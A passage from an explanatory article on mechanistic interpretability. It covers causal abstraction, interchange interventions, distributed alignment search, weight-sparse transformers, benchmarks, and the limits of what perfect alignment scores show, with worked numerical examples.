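Some English sentences don't fit the scheme at all. In Duneau's example, "green" and "reflects light in the 550 nanometre range" may apply to the same things, yet Mary can believe that grass is green without believing anything about nanometres. A model that builds the meaning of a sentence strictly from the meanings of its parts would treat the two beliefs as the same. Duneau avoids such cases, as well as idioms, by using only a small part of the language. Her stories have eight people, eight places and four objects, whereas current frontier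 models have to handle almost any text.

### Training a chosen causal graph into a network

Atticus Geiger and colleagues had earlier proposed interchange intervention training, a method that works with ordinary networks, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). Researchers begin with a structural causal model of how they want the network to reach its answers, and decide which neurons should represent each variable in the model. They then run the network on one input while replacing the activations of the chosen neurons with those from another input, and train it to give the output that the causal model gives when the corresponding variable's value is replaced in the same way.

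For example, suppose we want the network from the first section that adds three numbers to compute s = a + b and then s + c, with the first hidden neuron representing s. In the causal model, s is 4 for the first input, (1, 3, 5), and 8 for the second, (2, 6, 4). If we keep the first input but set s to 8, the output should be 8 + 5 = 13.

The first set of weights from that section passes this test. Its first neuron computes a + b, so swapping in that neuron's activation from the second input gives 8 + 5 = 13. In the other set, the first neuron computes a − b + c, which is 0 for the second input, and the second neuron stays at 6, so the output is 6. Both sets of weights always add correctly, so ordinary training doesn't favor either. Interchange intervention training counts the difference between 6 and 13 as an error and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

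*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) states that if this error falls to zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. But the definition of causal abstraction covers every pair of inputs, and training uses only some of them, so zero error in training does not fully guarantee it. The result also depends on which neurons the researchers assign to each variable.

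Swapping the chosen parts therefore has the effect that the causal model predicts, which ties them to their intended meaning more strongly than a label would. However, the researchers have to know the causal model beforehand. This is realistic for adding numbers, but nobody can write down a causal model of everything a chatbot does. The glucose paper applies the method to predicting blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, a narrow problem where expert knowledge already exists. Even there, a perfect match would only show that the network computes its predictions the way the causal model describes. If the causal model is wrong about the patient's body, training will reproduce the mistake.

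*pyvene* (2024), a software library for changing activations inside networks, supports this kind of training. Its documentation includes an example with OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which shows how to set up the method but doesn't show that it makes a language model readable. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tries to do without a causal model supplied by researchers. The learner receives no description of how the network is organised and has to predict the effects of interventions from the results of earlier ones. The researchers know the true structure of their artificial test problem, but use it only to mark the learner's answers.

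### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) let training determine almost all of the structure. The team, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A weight of zero is a missing connection, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs. They hope that such a network has too few connections to spread one concept over many neurons.

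Each training step updates the weights as usual, then keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number kept falls during training, until only about one weight in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. The team can make such a model wider without adding nonzero weights.

To see whether this had made the models easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, which they call a circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that were equally good at predicting code. When the team froze only the parts in the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuit was necessary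 as well as sufficient.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has only 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works as follows:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. At the end of the quoted text, the head's query is always positive, so it picks out the position of the opening mark.
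3. The head takes the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the current position. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between these parts and the rest of the network. Some of the parts keep the same meaning throughout the training data, but others respond to different things in other contexts. So the explanation is reliable for this task, but not for everything these parts do.

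### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

Gao and colleagues also tested their understanding on a second circuit. In Python, square brackets enclose a list, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit determines whether the model writes one or two. They found that an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and that a later head makes the model write two brackets if the average is high enough.

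An average is a poor way to count because it shrinks as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 they give only 0.02. The team therefore predicted that the model would write too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. They also made it write too many by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists, which suggests that they count in a similar way. Using the explanation to find new mistakes is better evidence for it than its agreement with cases the team had already studied.

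Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other jobs. The team also acknowledges that freezing parts at their average value is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the network.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The comparison includes one of Gao and colleagues' coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense language model with about 70 million parameters.

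### The cost of sparse wiring

In a model of fixed total size, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software and training methods could reduce the difference, but the team don't expect sparse models ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones, and consider it infeasible to build a readable frontier model this way. They hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. There are no comparable figures for DisCoCirc, because Duneau and colleagues tested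 it only on toy stories.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the activations of the two models at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model in both experiments had only four layers.

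## Matching a trained network to a causal graph

Most networks that people want to understand have already been trained, without a structure chosen beforehand. Researchers can still guess how such a network reaches its answers, express the guess as a small causal model, and test it. The test swaps activations as in interchange intervention training, but the weights stay fixed and a wrong output counts against the guess. If corresponding interventions on the network and the causal model always give matching results, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

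### Moving a sum from one run to another

The Stanford AI Lab explains the test with the network that adds three numbers. The guess, as before, is that the network first computes s = a + b and then adds c. Researchers choose a base input (1, 3, 5) and a source input (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, they replace the value of s in the base run with its value from the source run:

```
                   base       source      base, with s
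                 (1, 3, 5)   (4, 5, 6)   from the source
s = a + b            4           9              9
c                    5           6              5
output = s + c       9          15             14
```

The causal model predicts 14. Neither input sums to 14, so the network can't output 14 by giving its normal answer to either one.

The researchers then make the same swap in the network. If they suspect that the first hidden neuron holds s, they swap that neuron's activation. With the first set of weights from the opening section, its activation on the source input is 9 and the output is 14, as predicted. With the other set, its activation is 5 and the second neuron stays at 6, so the output is 11 instead of 14 and the guess is wrong for this network.

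The guess fails for the whole hidden layer, because a + b can't be determined from its activations. The inputs (1, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 4) give this network the same two activations, 3 and 6, although a + b is 4 for the first and 5 for the second.

The Stanford post counts the neuron as a match for s only if the network and the causal model agree on all inputs, so a single output of 14 isn't enough. Researchers can also swap the second neuron to check that it holds c, and the third to check that it does nothing.

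In their work on sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues froze parts of the network at their average activations, which may not occur on any real input. An interchange intervention uses only activations that the network produces on some real input, although it may combine them in new ways.

### Alignment maps

To run the test, researchers have to say which activations stand for which variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), defines an alignment map, which assigns a set of activations to each variable of the causal model and gives a function that translates the values of those activations into values of the variable. For inputs and outputs, the translation depends on how people use the network. If a positive output counts as "true", for example, the function turns every positive number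 into "true". For the variables in between, researchers have to find the translation by experiment.

The simplest kind of match is a constructive abstraction, in which each variable has its own neurons and shares them with no other variable. The following must hold for every input and every intervention on the network:

```
translate( network's result )  =  causal model's result, given the
                                  translated input and intervention
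```

Separate neurons are a strong assumption, and Geiger and colleagues show with a tiny network how it can fail. The network takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and has to determine whether both are true:

```
h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8        (positive means true)
```

The network gets all four cases right. The natural guess, that h1 stands for p and h2 for q, fails the following test. Take a base input with p = 0 and q = 1 and a source input with p = 1 and q = 1. If we give the base input the source's value of p, both p and q are true, so the causal model predicts "true". In the network, we replace the base input's h1 with the source's value, 0.60, and keep its h2 at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

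The failure occurs because the network's weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of both inputs. If we rotate the point (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees, we recover p and q exactly as separate coordinates. We can then swap only the coordinate for p, which gives (1, 1), and rotate the point forward again. The neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, the output is 0.08, and the answer is "true", as predicted.

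So the network does represent p and q separately, but along directions that don't line up with single neurons. In a distributed abstraction, each variable corresponds to a set of such directions, called a subspace, and the subspaces for different variables are at right angles to each other. One neuron can then help represent several variables.

### Distributed alignment search

In the example we knew the right angle because we knew the weights had turned the inputs by 20 degrees. In a layer with hundreds of neurons nobody knows the right rotation, so Geiger and colleagues use training to find it. Their method, distributed alignment search, works as follows:

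1. Choose a causal model with at least one intermediate variable, a layer of the network to search, and the number of dimensions to set aside for each variable.
2. Pick many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, swap the variable's value in the causal model and note the output.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the layer's activations with the same matrix, which starts out random. A rotation loses no information and can be undone.
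4. Replace the base run's coordinates in the variable's subspace with the source run's, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's output with the causal model's, and adjust the rotation to make them agree more often. The network and the causal model stay fixed.
6. Score the finished rotation on pairs that played no part in training it.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula, in which R is the rotation:

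```
new activations = undo R ( R(base)   outside the subspace
                         + R(source) inside the subspace )
```

The score is the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts. A score of 100% over all possible inputs means the causal model is an abstraction of the network, as far as these swaps can test it. Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline, because even a useless rotation may score about 50% when the output is yes or no and both are equally common.

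Training the rotation avoids an impractical search through sets of neurons. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, and far more in larger layers. On their smaller task, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation in about eight minutes on one graphics card. Later descriptions are more general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the rotation as one example of a learned invertible function, and includes a spare subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

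The method can only test a causal model that somebody has already thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first guess the algorithm and then look for where the network carries it out.

### Early results on small tasks

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, AA with BB and AB with CD are true, but AB with CC is false. They trained a three-layer network until it answered every question correctly, including questions about objects absent from the training data.

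They compared three causal models. The first has two intermediate variables, which record whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches. The second records only whether the left pair matches. The third stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the final step. All three always give the right answer, so we can't tell from the network's answers which of them it resembles.

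Distributed alignment search reached 100% for the model with both comparisons in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight dimensions for each variable. It reached 97% with only two dimensions each. The scores for this model fell to at most 67% in the second layer and about 50% in the third, which would make sense if the network had by then merged the two comparisons into an answer. The best score for the model with just the left comparison was 99%, in a wider network. The score for the model that stores the first object stayed near 50%.

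Neurons alone gave a much worse match. A search over blocks of neighbouring neurons reached at most 60% for the model with both comparisons, and the arrangement of single neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. The published scores are the best of three runs on the same pairs used to train the rotation, so they may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

A subspace that passes the test for "the left pair matches" could still contain a copy of the two objects, which a later layer then compares. Geiger and colleagues therefore searched inside the subspace for the identity of the first object, and scored only about 51%. The network seems to have stored the result of the comparison there without the objects.

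The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model that the team had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and adding "not" to both reverses the direction. The causal model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. It matched BERT's ninth layer with a score of 100%. But the subspace for the second variable could be split into two parts that represented the two words, with a score of up to 98%, so it encoded the words themselves rather than the relation between them. The team found this only by testing for a second, more detailed structure, because the 100% score had not revealed it.

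### Checking prices in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, which Geiger and colleagues had to choose by hand in the original method.

Alpaca's task was to say yes if an item's price lay between two given amounts, and no otherwise. The team restricted the task to price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many errors outside these limits. Within them, it answered 85% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues tested four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

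| What the causal model computes before the answer | Best score | Approximate score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the range, to compare with the price | 70% | 60% |
| The range as a single unit | 72% | 60% |

A swap can show whether a subspace holds the check on the lower limit or the final answer. In one example, the base question is whether $3.50 is between $1.30 and $8.55, and the answer is yes. The source question is whether $7.00 is between $3.00 and $6.00. The answer is no, but $7.00 is above the lower limit. If the subspace holds only the check on the lower limit, the swap replaces "true" with "true" and Alpaca should still say yes. If it holds the final answer, Alpaca should switch to no.

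Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against the limits. The two causal models that include these checks scored far above their baselines, while the other two gained only 10 to 12 points. The two high-scoring models aren't really alternatives, since the second adds another check to the first. Both high scores come from the best location in a search over seven layers and many positions in the text, and the team reported the best of three runs. Alpaca seemed to complete the checks around the tenth layer, shortly after reading the price, and later layers copied the results to the last position before the answer. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

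The strongest evidence comes from applying a finished alignment to new questions. The team trained a rotation on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and then used it unchanged on $2.51 to $5.51. It scored 95%, compared with 94% on the original range. An alignment for both checks scored 83% when the team put irrelevant text before the question, and the same when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". If the rotation had merely found a way to push Alpaca towards the word "yes", changing the answer words should have made it fail.

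Even on 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the best score was 71%. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca may use the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly miss the correct answer. Their causal models always give the correct answer, so we shouldn't expect them to fully match a network that makes mistakes. A better causal model would also predict the network's mistakes.

A low score doesn't prove that a network lacks a variable. The network may represent the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the researchers may have tested the wrong causal models. A perfect score is more informative, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other causal models might fit equally well.

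All four causal models concern Alpaca's calculation. They don't explain why anything costs what it does, and even a perfect match would not show that Alpaca understands prices as causes or effects.

### A common benchmark

Researchers initially tested each new method on tasks of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets fixed tasks, models and pairs of inputs. One part of the benchmark tests methods that locate causal variables. The largest model in this part is Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and this part counts only questions that the model answers correctly without a swap.

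In one task, the network reads that a box is brown and must choose the letter for "brown" from four options. The causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D with "brown" at D, and the source question has options Q to T with the right answer second, at R. Replacing the base question's position with the source's should make the network answer B, the second letter in the base question. Replacing the letter instead should make it answer R. A method that can't separate the two variables will get some of these cases wrong.

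Another task concerns facts about cities. Swapping Tokyo's country into a question about Paris should change the answer to "Which country?" but not the answer to "Which continent?" The answer should change for half of the questions, so a swap that never changes anything would be right about half the time.

In a third task, the model adds two-digit numbers, and the variable is whether to carry a one. 17 + 25 requires a carry because 7 + 5 is 12, while 30 + 47 doesn't. If we replace the first sum's carry value with the second's, the answer should drop from 42 to 32.

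The table gives scores for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What the method swaps | Position of the answer | Country of a city | Carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 53% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 37% (56%) |
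| Selected features from a sparse autoencoder | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) | 38% (55%) |
| The whole activation vector | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) | 35% (45%) |

Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In this benchmark, these features were no better than ordinary neurons, although researchers often hope they will correspond to concepts. Distributed alignment search did best overall. Mueller and colleagues point out that this isn't surprising, because it is the only one of these methods that uses the causal model to build its features. The others use it only to select among ready-made features.

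The methods clearly succeed for the position of the answer, but for countries they do only modestly better than doing nothing. For the carry, all the methods were at chance in Google's Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They suggest that these models may add without carrying a one, or may represent the carry in a way that rotations can't isolate.

Later in 2025, an open competition invited new entries to the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered this part, with two methods that add nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search during training. The simpler method raised Llama-3.1's average score for countries from 58% to 70%, but scored 53% for the carry, no better than before. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find variables the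 network doesn't have, and say the new results need further checks.

A middling score can also mean that a network follows the proposed causal model on some inputs and does something else on others. Theodora-Mara Pislar, Sara Magliacane and Atticus Geiger propose combining several causal models in *Combining causal models for more accurate abstractions of neural networks* (2025). Suppose a network carries a one when adding small numbers but estimates the answer to larger sums. Neither a causal model of carrying nor one of estimation would be right about all the sums, but a combination could be. The combination would have to specify which model applies to which inputs, since otherwise one could always pick the model that happened to fit.

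### One equation for several definitions

By 2026, researchers had several definitions of causal abstraction, with no agreement about which to use when. Some allowed only separate neurons for each variable, others allowed subspaces, and they also differed in the interventions they considered. In February 2026, Lorenz and Tull published *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, which treats these definitions as cases of one equation. They use the word "query" for anything one might use a model to work out, such as its output for a given input, or its output after an intervention. Each query is a string diagram, and the equation, read from bottom to top, is:

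```
         result                          result
           |                               |
      [translate]                [causal model's query]
           |                               |
   [network's query]        =         [translate]
           |                               |
     network's input                 network's input
```

The left side is the result of querying the network and then translating its output into the causal model's terms. The right side is the result of translating the input first and then querying the causal model. For the three-number network, the query is "run the base input with s taken from the source input". The network produces an activation that we read as 14, and the causal model also computes 14 when we give it the inputs as numbers.

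The equation for constructive abstraction has the same form, and its queries are interventions on separate groups of neurons. For distributed abstraction, the queries are interventions on subspaces instead. In category theory, a translation that satisfies such an equation for every query is called a natural transformation. Lorenz and Tull also cover interchange interventions and counterfactual queries, and they give a precise general definition of distributed abstraction, which earlier work had left partly implicit.

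Lorenz and Tull also separate two ways of pairing up the queries, with specific values or with the values left open. The causal model's query "set s to 9" has no single counterpart in a network with many neurons, because many patterns of activation may translate to 9. It is easier to start from the network, where each pattern translates to one value of s. The query "set s to whatever value I supply" does have a single counterpart, which is to overwrite the activations for s with whatever pattern I supply. Researchers have usually defined causal abstraction in terms of specific values, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the version with open values shows the underlying structure better.

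The equation doesn't require the models to be causal, so it also applies to other compositional models. Lorenz and Tull take first steps towards using it to explain quantum circuits in terms of ordinary causal models. The equation only defines a match, so researchers still need a method like distributed alignment search to find one.

### Matching every mechanism

These tests all compare query results. Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger condition, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires a match for each box in the causal model's diagram. Markus Englberger and Devendra Singh Dhami had independently proposed a definition that, after a correction, amounts to the same condition.

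Each box must correspond to a piece of the network that computes the activations standing for the box's output from the activations standing for its inputs. Running this piece and then translating its output must give the same value as translating its inputs and then applying the box. The pieces must also be connected in the same way as the boxes.

For example, suppose a causal model adds two whole numbers and then outputs whether the sum is at least 10. A network does the same, except that its activation for the sum is always rounded down to an even number. For 3 + 4 it is 6 instead of 7, and for 5 + 6 it is 10 instead of 11. Rounding never moves a sum from one side of 10 to the other, so the final answer is right on every input and after every swap of the sum. The network therefore gets a perfect score on a test of final answers alone. But it fails the stronger condition, because the box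 for addition does not match its piece of the network.

For Alpaca, the condition would require one piece of the network that checks the price against the lower limit, another that checks it against the upper limit, and a third that computes the answer from the two results. None of the three could depend on anything else in the network. This is a demanding condition for a densely connected transformer. A model built one mechanism at a time can meet it by design, for example if a small neural network computes each mechanism exactly.

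The condition still wouldn't rule out every misleading label. BERT's subspace for "the first word implies the second" encoded the two words, and a translation could look up whether one implies the other. The box and its piece of the network would then match, even though the translation rather than the network had computed the implication. Lorenz and Tull prove which ways of grouping a network's variables satisfy the stronger condition, but leave to future work how often typical abstractions meet it.

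## When a perfect match shows nothing

In the BERT example, the translation could do part of the computing. A rotation can add only a little in this way, but the general definition of a distributed abstraction allows any translation that can be undone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when researchers use all of this freedom. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some alignment map perfectly matches any network to any algorithm for the same task. ("Algorithm" is their word for the simple causal model.)

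### A map that does the computing

A tiny invented network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and its task is to output p. It copies the inputs into two hidden neurons, so h1 = p and h2 = q, and it outputs 1 if h1 is above 0.5. Now suppose somebody guesses that it uses this roundabout algorithm:

```
v      = 1 if p and q differ, otherwise 0
output = 1 if v and q differ, otherwise 0
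```

The algorithm always outputs p, so it solves the task. But the network never compares p with q, so the guess is wrong.

With a rotation, the test correctly rejects the guess. For the base input (0, 0), swapping in v from the source (1, 0) or (0, 1) should change the output to 1. Swapping it in from (1, 1) should leave the output at 0, because v is 0 there. But under a rotation, the change that (1, 1) makes to h1 is the sum of the changes that the other two sources make. If each of those sources lifts h1 above 0.5, then (1, 1) lifts it above 1, and the network outputs 1 instead of 0.

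The following map passes the test:

```
translate:  (h1, h2)  →  (1 if h1 and h2 differ, otherwise 0;   h2)
undo:       (v,  h2)  →  (1 if v  and h2 differ, otherwise 0;   h2)
```

For the base (0, 0) and the source (0, 1), the algorithm combines v = 1 from the source with q = 0 from the base and outputs 1. In the network, the map takes the base to (0, 0) and the source to (1, 1). Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (1, 0), and undoing the map gives h1 = 1, so the network outputs 1 as predicted. The same happens for all 16 pairs of base and source, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. But the map did both comparisons, and the network only read off h1.

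### How the proof works

This map was made for one algorithm. The proof by Sutter and colleagues uses a cruder method that works for all of them, given five assumptions:

1. Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
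3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some pattern of activations would make the later layers clearly give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The assumption fails for the three-number network whose hidden activations don't determine a + b, so no map, however complex, could recover that sum from them.

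We can illustrate the method by numbering the four inputs of the tiny network: (0, 0) is 1, (1, 0) is 2, (0, 1) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4. The map replaces each hidden state with the number of its input, written twice, so input 3 becomes (3, 3). The first number stands for v and the second is the spare. Either number alone identifies the input, so we can look up anything the algorithm would compute from that input.

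Swapping v from input 3 into a run on input 1 gives (3, 1), which no ordinary input produces, so we can choose which activations the inverse map assigns to it. The algorithm outputs 1 here, so we choose an unused pair of activations for which the network also outputs 1, such as (0.9, 0.3). We do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs. The finished map is a table of the right answers, and a similar table would work for any other algorithm that outputs p.

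There are enough unused activations even for an infinite list of inputs. If a pattern of activations clearly leads to some answer, so do all the patterns close to it, and even a tiny region contains more patterns than an infinite list can include. The full proof builds such a map layer by layer. The map also gives the right value for every intermediate variable after every swap, so checking those values as well would not expose it.

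Without a swap, undoing the map restores the original activations, so the network gives its usual answer. A map therefore can't correct a mistake that the network makes in an ordinary run, which is why the proof assumes that the network solves the task.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The proof shows that these maps exist, but not that training could find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation, and varied the network's size.

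They first used the puzzle about two pairs of objects. With rotations, scores fell sharply by the third layer, as they had for Geiger and colleagues. With a large non-linear map, the scores were close to 100% in every layer. The conclusion that the network makes its comparisons early therefore depends on which maps researchers allow. The most complex map also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

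The causal model that stores the first object still scored only about 50% with every kind of map. The team checked 1.28 million random inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network had apparently kept the necessary information. But inputs with the same answer could have activations so similar that they were hard to tell apart. A map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, while one trained on 1.28 million scored at most 55% on its own training examples. The team concluded that their map was probably too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

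The second task was indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name.

Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models ever learn the task. Yet with a complex map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of all four sizes with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. These randomly initialised models break the fifth assumption, but they can still reach 100% because the score counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map determines which activations the later layers receive.

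The team also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. A four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

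These results mostly held when the team repeated part of the experiment on five more versions of the model, each trained from a different random start. One version never learned the task, and the team found no good map for another, possibly because they hadn't trained the map well enough.

Sutter and colleagues call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps, such as rotations, may miss variables that a network stores in another form. If they allow any map at all, a perfect score no longer distinguishes a trained network from a random one. Nobody has a principled rule for choosing a set of maps between these extremes.

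### Many circuits and more than one algorithm

Researchers can also find rival explanations without any elaborate map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was so small that they could try every group of neurons. They tested two algorithms:

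```
1.   (A or B)       and   not (A and B)
2.   (A and not B)  or    (B and not A)
```

The algorithms always give the same answer but reach it by different steps. For example, when A and B are both true, one of the first algorithm's two intermediate values is true, while both of the second's are false. Each algorithm matched the network in more than one place with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. In total, the team found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to neurons with that accuracy.

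They also tried the opposite strategy of first looking for circuits that can do the task without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, and found 25 in which the activations matched every gate's definition exactly.

Some of this variety may be harmless. If two neurons carry the same signal, it may not matter which one a researcher names. But the two algorithms describe different computations, and the test can't show which of them the network carries out.

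*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction adds this information by giving each variable its own neurons. But Méloux and colleagues did this too and still found many possible assignments, so specifying the neurons does not make an explanation unique.

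Further tests can eliminate some of the candidates. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between circuits, divides a toy network into a candidate circuit and everything else. It then swaps one part or the other between a normal run and a corrupted run, and scores the circuit on four properties:

- Sufficiency: the normal circuit restores the behaviour in a corrupted run.
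- Necessity: the corrupted circuit destroys the behaviour in a normal run.
- Completeness: the rest of the network can't restore the behaviour without the circuit.
- Independence: the circuit keeps working when the rest of the network is corrupted.

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but a single set of neurons scored highest on both completeness and independence, the tests that varied the rest of the network. Those tests could not show which connections between the chosen neurons belonged to the circuit, because circuits with the same neurons but different connections all scored the same. For some pairs of these circuits, neither contained all of the other's connections. The post suggests that swapping activations may be unable to identify the right connections, and that researchers may have to study the weights directly.

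### Which claims the evidence supports

If several explanations pass the same test, researchers have to be careful about what they claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that they should specify what they want to measure, which interventions they will use and which explanations the results can't tell apart. Their main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

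| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Researchers can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism for refusal, or it will work against new attacks |
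| For one harmful request that the model obeyed, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The same change would work for other requests |

The rows correspond to associational, interventional and counterfactual questions. Swapping activations normally gives interventional evidence. In one of their case studies, Joshi and colleagues consider an experiment in which changing some parts of a network changes its behaviour on average. This shows that the change is sufficient to alter the behaviour. It doesn't show that the network needs those parts or that no other parts could do the same job, but researchers imply both if they call the parts "the mechanism".

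Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to find out how common such overstatements are. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of words like "encodes" or phrases like "the circuit". The team judged a claim's strength partly by its verb, so the count includes claims by researchers who used a strong verb loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's undeveloped terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

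They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strict for a claim about one activation in one run, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only that activation changed. Showing that the activation represents refusal is harder, because that depends on the alignment map.

Some researchers accept several explanations as long as each one helps them predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view as one possible response to their results. Joshi and colleagues object that a method that works in one setting may fail in another, and that researchers need to know which assumptions it depends on. For example, some edits to a model's knowledge stop working when someone rephrases the question. But Joshi and colleagues agree that different uses require different amounts of precision. Finding the subspace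 for a group of related concepts may be enough to steer a model, whereas editing a single fact requires separating the individual elements.

### Restricting maps to linear ones

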